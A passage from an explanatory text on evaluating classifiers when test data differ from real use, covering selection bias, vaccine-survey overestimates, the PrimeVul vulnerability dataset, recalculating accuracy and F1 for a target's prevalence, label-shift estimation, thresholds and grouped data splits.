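An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains no excluded cases to compare with the included ones. Meng suggests borrowing plausible values from similar datasets whose true averages later became known. In a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, for example, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An evaluator can also, more roughly,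 try several values of ρ and see how much the accuracy changes. In the spam example, even values between −0.01 and 0.01 allow an error of up to four percentage points in either direction.

The F1 score isn't an average over cases, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to recall, which is an average over the truly positive cases, and to precision, which is an average over the cases flagged as positive. Each has its own ρ and f, so selection can raise one and lower the other.

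### Vaccine surveys as a measured case

Researchers seldom know the true average, so they usually have to guess ρ. They did know the share of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys.

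| Survey | Typical size | Who could take part | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | households with a known phone number or e-mail address | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Delphi–Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were far from the CDC's figure. In April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10. The CDC's count could be off, but even if it were off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook survey would still be between 14 and 20 points too high.

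Weighting did not remove the error from these surveys. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Delphi–Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points. It weighted by age and gender but not by education or race, which explains part of the error. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Within groups of the same education and race, the people who answered were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. If so, inclusion in the sample depended on vaccination itself, which weighting by background can't correct.

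*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same ranking in India. Both surveys it examined overstated first-dose vaccination between May and September 2021, and the larger one, which was not a designed random sample, did worse than a smaller designed survey. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's accuracy, with "classified correctly" in place of "vaccinated".

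### Training a classifier to tell the sample from the target

Tracing how the sample was selected depends on someone remembering every step. Comparing the data directly requires only unlabelled cases from the target population, which are often easy to obtain. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*.

1. Take equal numbers of cases from the sample and from the target. Mark the first group 0 and the second 1, and ignore whether a message is spam.
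2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a held-out half.
3. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the input.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out half.
5. Compare that accuracy with 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

If the two groups come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(1 / (4n)), where n is the number of held-out cases. With 1,000 cases this is 0.016, so an accuracy above about 0.526 is significant at the 5% level. Under Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation of the test's power, a classifier whose real accuracy is 0.55 would exceed that threshold about 94% of the time. With 100 held-out cases it would reach significance only about 26% of the time, so a non-significant result from a test this small is weak evidence that the groups have the same distribution.

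The comparison is valid only if the inputs contain no traces of how the messages were collected. If the sample's messages are stored in one file format and the target's in another, the classifier will separate them perfectly by format, and the result won't show whether the messages themselves differ.

The classifier's accuracy also indicates how much the sample and target differ. An accuracy of a means, apart from chance, that some group of inputs has a share in the target that differs from its share in the sample by at least 2a − 1. The difference may be larger, because a better classifier might find more differences. In the earlier example of a filter trained on short messages, the best possible classifier labels every message longer than 1,000 characters "target" and reaches an accuracy of 0.75. The implied difference is 0.5, which matches the actual difference, since long messages make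 up half of the target and none of the sample.

To find out what the difference is, the evaluator can read the held-out cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target and check which features it relies on most. For the firm, both would point to long messages.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested this method against others on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they altered in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of one class. The alternative that did best overall compares the probabilities that the model under evaluation assigns to each class in the sample with those it assigns in the target. It tests one class at a time and lowers the significance level to account for the number of classes.

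| Target cases available | Shifts detected by the sample-against-target classifier | Shifts detected from the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 47% |
| 500 | 42% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |

When there are few target cases, it is therefore better to start with the model's own outputs. The trained classifier is still worth running because it can show which inputs differ.

A detected difference between the samples may not reduce a model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Statistical tests detected the shift, but the model did just as well. The tests even detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues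 (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, also criticize tests that use only inputs for flagging changes that don't reduce performance, which matters even more when such tests run continuously on live data.

A match can be just as misleading, because comparing inputs can't reveal concept shift, as with the marketing team's newsletters. It also can't reveal that a collection has the right number of messages containing links but that too many of those messages are spam.

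Finding out whether a difference matters requires labels. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target and checking the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than labelling every case, and in their experiments it separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. The method is better for detecting a harmful shift than for estimating accuracy on the target population. In the message-length example, it would select long messages, where the filter's accuracy is 0.50, while its accuracy on the whole target population is 0.75.

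### A vulnerability dataset built again from scratch

The way a dataset is built can also change what its labels mean. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the datasets used to train and test models that detect security flaws in software. Each model reads one function, a self-contained piece of a program, and decides whether it is vulnerable.

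Most of the large datasets were labelled automatically. Their creators collected commits (saved sets of changes to a program) that fixed a known vulnerability, and labelled the earlier version of every function changed in those commits as vulnerable. But programmers who fix a flaw often tidy up other functions in the same commit. In manual checks of random samples, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset, and 24% of those in CodeXGLUE were actually vulnerable.

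The training sets also contained copies of 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in the CVEFixes dataset.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They removed exact copies, trained on older commits and tested on newer ones. In their manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. Each figure comes from only 50 functions, so the true rate for the second rule could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

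They then fine-tuned StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, on each dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |

The accuracy rose slightly while the F1 score fell sharply. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 97.3%. The scores imply that the model trained on BigVul flagged about 83 functions, of which 12 were vulnerable, and that after retraining it flagged about 247, of which 85 were vulnerable.

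Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the copies, the class mix and the order in time at once, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each change contributed. The published scores do limit how much two of the changes could have contributed.

The difference in class mix can explain only a small part of the drop in F1. The model's accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply that between 4% and 8% of BigVul's test functions are labeled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul. If the model's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, its F1 at this lower share would still have been at least about 56%. The imbalance might also have hampered training. To test this, Ding and colleagues retrained a smaller model, UniXcoder, weighting mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily. Its F1 rose a little, but it still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions when false alarms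 were limited to 0.5% of benign ones.

Exact copies can't explain much either. Even if the model classified every copied function correctly only because it had memorized it, removing them all would leave an F1 of about 62% on BigVul. Near-copies, and functions from the same commit that were divided between the training and test sets, could have inflated the score further, but nobody counted them.

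The labels are the most likely cause of the fall to 3%. Three quarters of BigVul's positive cases were mostly functions that someone had changed while fixing something else, so a model trained on them learned a different concept from the one PrimeVul tests. This concept shift came entirely from the labelling. Retraining on better labels recovered 15 points of F1, though the new training data also included other projects. The remaining gap, from 18% to 68%, suggests that much of the old score was due to an easier test.

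*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to doubt that such models had learned to recognise flaws. A classifier trained on 23 simple measurements of a function, such as its number of loops and local variables, reached an F1 of 20.3% on PrimeVul, compared with 20.7% for the best fine-tuned language model. The general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing.

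As of 2026, far more capable systems have replaced all of these models. The newer systems can work as agents that explore a whole project and run its code, which is a different task from judging a single function by its text. PrimeVul's scores are still good evidence of how much a flawed dataset can mislead, but they are a poor guide to how well AI can find vulnerabilities in software today.

### What reports disclose and what the law asks

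People outside a company can compare its test set with their own population only if someone publishes who was in it. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the numbers and the product's performance for the same groups, and only eight did so for ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by group. One author designed and carried out the review, so it may have missed or misclassified some studies, but probably not enough to change the overall findings.

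They also show how much an overall score can hide. If a group makes up a share x of the test cases and the overall accuracy is A, the group's accuracy could be as low as 1 − (1 − A) / x, which happens when all the errors fall on that group. With an overall score of 84% and a group that makes up 47% of the cases, the group's own score could be 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero. (Walston and colleagues apply the formula to recall, where x should strictly be the group's share of the patients who have the disease.)

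If the group makes up a share x of the test set and a larger share t of the target population, accuracy in the target population could be as low as 1 − t(1 − A) / x, where A is accuracy on the test set. This assumes the model is as accurate within each group as it was on the test set. For example, a product's accuracy could fall from 95% on a test set where 10% of patients are over 80 to 80% in a hospital where 40% are. A drop this large is unlikely, but an evaluator can't rule it out without results by group.

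*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined official documents for products approved in Japan. The documents didn't give performance by age, sex or ethnicity for any product, but gave it by make of scanner for three. One of these three products, which detects lung nodules, had a recall of 65% on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the people and the setting in which it will be used. Providers will also have to document where the data came from and how they were collected. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers will have to state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions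 for use. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for representativeness or accuracy. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

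## Recalculating accuracy and F1 for the target's class mix

Test sets often contain a much larger share of positive cases than the target population, because positives are rare and developers collect extra ones. An evaluator can correct for this with arithmetic alone if the model's recall and false positive rate are the same in the test set and the target population. Its accuracy and F1 score in the target population then depend only on those two rates and the target's prevalence.

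### The two formulas

Let t be the recall, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence. A share p of all cases is positive and the model flags a share t of those, so true positives make up pt of all cases. In the same way, false negatives make up p(1 − t), false positives (1 − p)f and true negatives (1 − p)(1 − f). Accuracy is the sum of the two correct shares:

accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

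F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which becomes 2pt / (2pt + (1 − p)f + p(1 − t)). Dividing the top and bottom by p gives

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − p)/p)

Accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive rate t and the true negative rate 1 − f, so it always lies between them. In the F1 formula, prevalence p appears only in the term f(1 − p)/p, which is the number of false positives per truly positive case. That number grows without limit as positives become rarer, so F1 falls towards zero.

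*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) writes most of the common measures in terms of the same three quantities. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the second formula to compute F1 for a chosen class mix and calls the result calibrated F1. Weighting the test cases gives the same result. If positives make up 50% of the test set and 1% of the target population, each positive case gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.50 and each negative case a weight of 0.99 / 0.50. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) combines similar weights with the costs of different errors.

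### Two filters at four prevalences

Suppose filter A has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, while filter B has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.01.

| Share of spam | Accuracy of A | F1 of A | Accuracy of B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.795 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.950 | 0.79 | 0.951 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.950 | 0.28 | 0.986 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 0.950 | 0.04 | 0.990 | 0.10 |

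A's accuracy never changes because t and 1 − f are equal. B's accuracy rises as legitimate messages become a larger share of the mail, because B does better on them, but its F1 falls. At 1% spam, B's accuracy of 0.986 is still below the 0.99 of a filter that flags nothing.

The ranking changes too. A has a higher F1 than B only when spam makes up more than about 5.5% of the mail. In 10,000 messages of which 100 are spam, A catches 95 and wrongly flags 495 legitimate ones, while B catches 60 and wrongly flags 99. A therefore catches 35 more spam messages but also wrongly flags 396 more legitimate ones, or about 11 for each extra spam message caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed spam message is compared with a lost legitimate one, which F1 doesn't take into account.

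The baseline for judging an F1 score also depends on prevalence. A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the proportion of spam. This is 0.67 at 50% spam and 0.02 at 1%. An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is therefore no better than flagging everything, while an F1 of 0.28 at 1% spam is far better.

Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, shows that the precision curve bends most sharply at a prevalence of √f / (√t + √f), which is 19% for filter A and 11% for filter B. At that point, a fall of one percentage point in prevalence lowers precision by about one point, and below it each further point lowers it by more. Above it, F1 is always at least two thirds of its value at 100% prevalence. Below it, a small error in the prevalence makes a large difference to the recalculated score. A filter can still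 be useful there, so Balayla's description of classifiers as starting to fail below this point is too strong.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares this recalculation with measurements of one detector on three pools of data, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the cases were positive. The measured precision in the third pool was 0.183. The recalculation gave 0.177, whereas averaging the precision from the first two pools gives 0.955. The recalculation used recall measured in the third pool, so the comparison supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that recall stays the same from one pool to another.

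### From a published report to a score for the target

An evaluator who has only someone else's report can proceed as follows.

1. Recover t and f from the report.
2. Find the prevalence in the target population, or a range for it.
3. Put the three numbers into the formulas.
4. Repeat the calculation at both ends of the range.

Many reports give neither t nor f directly, but accuracy, F1 and the test set's prevalence p₀ are enough:

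t = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2p₀ × (1 − F1))

f = (1 − accuracy − p₀(1 − t)) / (1 − p₀)

The firm's spam filter had an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.593 on a test set with 10% spam. The first formula gives t = 0.593 × 0.11 / (0.2 × 0.407) = 0.80, and the second gives f = (0.11 − 0.02) / 0.9 = 0.10. If the leaked address list raises spam to 40% of the mail, the same filter's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86, while its F1 rises to 1.6 / (1.8 + 0.15) = 0.82.

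If a report gives accuracy, recall and false positive rate but leaves out the prevalence, the evaluator can solve the accuracy formula for it: p₀ = (accuracy − (1 − f)) / (t − (1 − f)). Baygin and colleagues also use this relation to check reports for consistency. If the accuracy is outside the range between t and 1 − f, the three figures can't all come from the same table of counts. When t and 1 − f are nearly equal, rounding makes the result useless, and for filter A, where they are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

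All the numbers must come from the same test set and the same decision threshold. Averages over several rounds of cross-validation don't satisfy the formulas exactly. The F1 score must also be for the positive class. Many papers report a "macro F1", which averages over the classes, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two formulas in use under that name. Their values can differ by as much as 0.5.

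The range in step 4 needs only two calculations because each score moves in only one direction as prevalence rises. If spam makes up between 5% and 15% of the mail, the firm's accuracy lies between 0.885 and 0.895 and its F1 between 0.43 and 0.68. These ranges assume that t and f are exact, but the firm measured t on only 100 spam messages (95% interval about 0.71 to 0.87) and f on 900 legitimate ones (0.08 to 0.12). F1 would be about 0.35 with prevalence, t and f all at their least favourable ends, and about 0.74 with all three at their most favourable.

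For rare classes, the uncertainty in the false positive rate f matters most. Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.90 raises no false alarms on 300 negative test cases. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. In a population with 0.1% positives, F1 would be 0.95 if the rate were zero and 0.15 if it were 1%. A test set for such a population therefore needs thousands of negative cases.

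### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled cases

The target's prevalence may be on record, as with disease rates, or a small labelled random sample may provide it. If neither is available, the model's own predictions can give an estimate. The share of cases the model flags is a poor one, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If q is the flagged share, then q = pt + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives the confusion-matrix correction:

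p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the firm installs its filter in a new branch office, where it flags 1,350 of the first 10,000 messages. The flagged share is q = 0.135, so the estimated spam share is p = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5% of the branch's mail. The filter's F1 there is about 0.43.

The 95% interval for p, including the sampling error in t, f and q, runs from about 2% to 8%, which corresponds to F1 scores from 0.24 to 0.54. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 900 legitimate test messages used to measure f, so collecting more unlabelled mail would hardly narrow the interval. The corrected prevalence is negative if the model flags a smaller share of messages than f. This suggests either sampling error or a change in the false positive rate.

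The correction uses only whether each case is above or below the threshold. Many models also output a probability for every case, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed in 2002 how to use it. Their method is an application of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. Here the labels are missing. With p₀ as the prevalence in the training data, the steps for two classes are:

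1. Start with p = p₀.
2. Convert each case's probability to odds, multiply them by [p / (1 − p)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], and convert back.
3. Set p to the average of the new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original probabilities, until p stops changing.

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages gives every message a spam probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. In the new mail, 26% of messages get 0.8. Expectation-maximisation's successive estimates of p are 0.36, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and they settle at 0.10. The confusion-matrix correction gives the same answer in one step, (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.10, because two output values contain no more information than a yes or no. When the model gives more than two distinct probabilities, expectation-maximisation can use the extra information.

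Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced data and applied them to data with other class mixes. On an artificial dataset with 10% positives, their method estimated 14.7% and the simpler confusion-matrix correction estimated 18.1%. On a diabetes dataset with 20% positives, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%, although the confusion-matrix correction was closer on one of the three medical datasets. That correction was probably at a disadvantage because they filled in the confusion matrix from the training data, where recall looks too high and the false positive rate too low. An evaluator should use held-out data instead.

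Expectation-maximisation works well only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 are positive. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared both approaches on CIFAR-10 photographs with a severe change in class mix, measuring the mean squared error of the estimated class ratios. With 2,500 validation images and raw network outputs, the error was 0.014 for expectation-maximisation and 0.005 for a modern version of the confusion-matrix correction. After a good calibration step, the errors were 0.001 and 0.004 respectively. The simpler confusion-matrix correction is therefore safer for a model whose calibration nobody has checked.

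Both methods assume pure label shift. If the mix of inputs has also changed for other reasons, both still produce a number, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* points out that unlabelled cases no longer determine the new prevalence without further assumptions. A partial check is to repeat the confusion-matrix correction at several decision thresholds, each with its own t and f. Under label shift, all of them should give the same prevalence, apart from chance variation. If the branch office's mail came out as 5% spam at one threshold and 16% at a stricter one, the firm should trust neither figure.

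### How the decision threshold interacts with prevalence

A model's recall and false positive rate depend on its threshold. Filters A and B could be the same model, with a low threshold for A and a high one for B. The low threshold would then give the higher F1 at 50% spam, and the high threshold would do so at 1%. A recalculated score describes the model at its old threshold, which may no longer suit the target's class mix.

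The odds adjustment above shows how far the threshold may have to move. Suppose a calibrated model, trained on equal numbers of spam and non-spam messages, gives a message a 0.5 probability of being spam. In a population with 1% spam, the probability for that message is about 0.01. A message to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 is as likely to be spam as not in that population.

If the probabilities are calibrated for the population, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half the best achievable F1. Flagging one more case that has probability g of being positive adds 2g to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2g is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore never above 0.5, and it is 0.15 for a model whose best achievable F1 is 0.30.

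The threshold with the highest F1 may be a poor choice in practice. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting the threshold for one set of scores, in a constructed example where a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. F1 ranged from 0.515 to 0.738. The threshold with the highest F1 also had the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, and the threshold with the lowest F1 had the lowest cost, 274 per 1,000.

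A fixed threshold can also make one model look better than another when it isn't. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested whether large language models can improve a logistic regression by suggesting plausible values for its coefficients. The baseline was an ordinary logistic regression that pulls its coefficients towards zero. For one comparison, they trained the models on 316 women aged 29 or younger, of whom 21% had diabetes, and tested them on 372 older women, of whom 49.5% had diabetes.

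At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model with the suggested coefficients had an F1 score on the older women 0.089 higher than the baseline's, with a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.143. Langseth and colleagues then chose a threshold for each model by cross-validation on the younger women only, which gave 0.25 for every model. At that threshold, the baseline's F1 on the older women rose from 0.56 to 0.72, above the 0.65 that the other model had reached at 0.5, and the other model no longer had an advantage. The same happened to all eight F1 gains that had looked significant on the diabetes data and on a heart disease dataset.

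The baseline ranked the patients nearly as well as the model with the suggested coefficients. But its probabilities were too low for a population with more than twice the diabetes rate, so it missed many cases at a threshold of 0.5. The suggested coefficients made the probabilities more extreme, which happened to help at that threshold. They also had some real benefit, mainly better probabilities on the heart disease data. Comparisons should set the threshold for every model, including the baseline, in the same way and without using the target's labels.

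Adjusting the model to the new prevalence is less reliable than recalculating its scores. In experiments by Saerens and colleagues, adjusting the model's probabilities raised accuracy whenever the class mix had clearly changed. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues found that, under severe shift, accuracy on their ten-class problems rose only slightly, while average recall fell sharply because the adjusted model neglected the rare classes. An evaluator who adjusts the model has to measure t and f again, since the old values no longer apply.

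### What other measures hold constant

Several other measures depend less on prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true labels and predictions, and runs from −1 to 1. The table shows them for filters A and B as the share of spam falls from 50% to 1%.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Filter with the higher score at 1% |
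|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0.795 to 0.986 | B |
| Precision | 0.95 to 0.16 | 0.98 to 0.38 | B |
| F1 | 0.95 to 0.28 | 0.75 to 0.46 | B |
| MCC | 0.90 to 0.38 | 0.64 to 0.47 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0.795 to 0.795 | A |

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence because it is the accuracy at a prevalence of 50%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats the choice between measures as a choice of assumed class mix. Using ordinary accuracy means assuming that the target has the same mix as the test set. Using balanced accuracy means assuming equal classes, which is badly wrong for a population with 1% spam. With prior-adjusted accuracy, the evaluator can specify any mix.

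MCC uses all four counts and stays the same if someone swaps the positive and negative classes, so some researchers recommend it as a standard measure. But it also depends on prevalence. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, MCC falls from 0.70 on the development data to 0.56 in deployment.

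ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It covers every possible threshold and doesn't change with prevalence as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Li compared 18 measures in simulations with 156 combinations of data and found that ROC-AUC varied least, both in its values and in how it ranked models, which Li considers a reason to prefer it. Although this stability is useful for describing a model, it doesn't help forecast how the model will do in a particular population, because the number of false alarms per real case changes with prevalence.

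ROC-AUC also doesn't measure how well the threshold in use works. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a collection of fake news articles, one model had a ROC-AUC of 0.987 on unfamiliar topics, but at its actual threshold its F1 was 0.807 and about 30% of the articles it flagged were genuine. The audit recommends reporting F1 at a matched class mix, so that readers don't mistake a badly placed threshold for a poor ability to tell the classes apart.

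Precision at a fixed false positive rate suits a team that can handle only a certain number of false alarms. Each model's threshold is set so that it flags, say, 1% of negative cases. With recall t and prevalence p, its precision is then pt / (pt + 0.01(1 − p)). Precision changes with prevalence, but the ranking of the models doesn't, because the model with the highest recall at its threshold has the highest precision at every prevalence. This makes it a good way to compare malware detectors, for example, whose scores depend heavily on the ratio of malware to harmless programs in the test. However, a 1% false positive rate may be far too high if positives are very rare.

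### The cases for and against F1

F1 is most useful where true negatives are uninteresting or hard to count. A search engine leaves out billions of irrelevant pages, so a measure that gave credit for each of them would be close to 1 for any search engine. Users notice how many of the results are relevant and how many relevant pages are missing, and F1 combines the two. Its dependence on prevalence is appropriate if the evaluator computes it at the target's prevalence, because the mix of correct and false alarms that users see also depends on how common positives are.

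Critics of F1 object that it gives precision and recall equal weight however harmful each kind of error is, changes if you swap the positive and negative classes, and can't be compared across test sets with different class mixes. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) add an argument about LLM judges, which are language models that label the responses of other models. Developers use them to compare, for example, how often different models violate a safety policy. If the true violation rates of two models differ by Δ, the judge measures a difference of (t − f)Δ on average, where t is its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. A judge is therefore better for this purpose when t − f is larger. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + t − f) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as t − f.

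Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and the second has 0.57 and 0.08. The second judge has a slightly higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but the first has a clearly higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). If two models' violation rates truly differed by 10 percentage points, the first judge would show a difference of about 6 points and the second about 5. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 62% for choosing by F1.

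The formula is correct but leaves out noise. A judge that flags more responses has more random variation in its counts, and dividing by t − f undoes the shrinkage but doesn't remove this noise. The ability to detect a small difference depends on (t − f) / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of responses the judge flags. In the example above, this ratio is 1.55 for the first judge and 1.53 for the second, so the two judges are practically equal at detecting a small difference.

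In another example from the same paper, 20% of responses are violations. Balanced accuracy is higher for a judge with recall t = 0.25 and false positive rate f = 0.025 than for one with t = 0.20 and f = 0. The ratio is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the second would need about 25% fewer responses to detect the same small difference. At a given prevalence, MCC ranks judges in the same order as this ratio. The simulation includes sampling noise, but it draws t and f at random between 0 and 1, so half of its judges are worse than chance. Few real candidates are that bad, and F1 can be high for a judge that flags nearly everything, so the simulation probably overstates how much worse F1 would do in practice.

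The argument is still a good reason not to choose judges by F1 on a test set with an arbitrary class mix. But it doesn't make balanced accuracy the right measure for a spam filter, whose users care about the messages it flags and misses.

### When recall and the false positive rate don't carry over

The recalculation assumes that the cases in each class are as hard to classify in the target population as in the sample. Suppose the firm's filter catches 95% of obvious spam and 65% of subtle spam, and the test set contained equal amounts of both, so recall is 0.80. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary mail and 30% of newsletters, and that newsletters made up a fifth of the legitimate test messages, so the false positive rate is 0.10. In another office, 80% of the spam is subtle and half of the legitimate mail is newsletters, so recall is 0.71 and the false positive rate is 0.175.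 If spam is 10% of the mail in both offices, the recalculation gives an F1 of 0.59 for both, but the true value in the second office is 0.43.

The firm could fix this by measuring t and f separately for each type of message and weighting them by how common each type is in the new office. It would need to know which types matter, have enough labelled examples of each, and know the mix of types within spam and within legitimate mail.

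Recalculating cannot correct the scores of the filter whose sample contained only short messages. That sample already had the target's class mix, so both scores stay at 1.00. Estimating the prevalence from unlabelled mail would introduce another error. The filter flags 75% of the target's messages, and with a measured recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, the correction would put the share of spam at 75% instead of the true 50%.

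## Splitting the data so that the test resembles real use

The recalculated F1 score overestimated how well the filter would do at the other office because that office's mail was harder to sort. If the firm's collection already covers several offices, the firm can check for a drop like this before installing the filter anywhere new by training it on all the offices but one and testing it on the office left out.

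### Choosing what to hold out

Each way of splitting the data makes something different new to the model.

| Split | What is new in the test set | Example for the spam filter | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | other cases from the same collection | one message in five, drawn at random | the filter will sort more mail like the mail in the collection |
| Grouped | a patient, author or project | every message from a fifth of the mailboxes | new employees will use the filter |
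| By time | a later period | train on January to September, test on October to December | the filter will run next quarter without retraining |
| By source | a hospital, company or dataset | all the mail of one office | new offices will install the filter |

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend holding out whole units of whatever kind will be new when people use the model. In one of their examples, researchers cut EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, into short segments. A random split puts segments from the same person into both the training and the test set, so a classifier can score well partly by recognising people. The resulting score is probably too high for a device that doctors will use on new patients, though it is fair for one that will go on monitoring the same people.

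To fix this, the evaluator has to hold out all of a person's segments together. More elaborate random splits aren't enough. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the others. Repeating this with new random divisions makes the average score steadier, but the score still measures performance on people who are also in the training set. Testing on one segment at a time has the same problem, because the person's other segments stay in the training set.

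Grouping also affects the margin of error. For a claim about new people, Baygin and colleagues count 600 segments from 30 people as 30 independent cases, which is the most cautious choice. If the model's errors on segments from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the 600 segments are equivalent to about 600 / (1 + 19ρ) independent ones, which is 125 for ρ = 0.2 and 30 for ρ = 1.

Sometimes a model will be used on data that is new in several ways at once. For example, a firm that plans to sell its mail filter to other companies next year should train it on older mail from some companies and test it on later mail from the rest.

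### Android malware from 2014 to 2018

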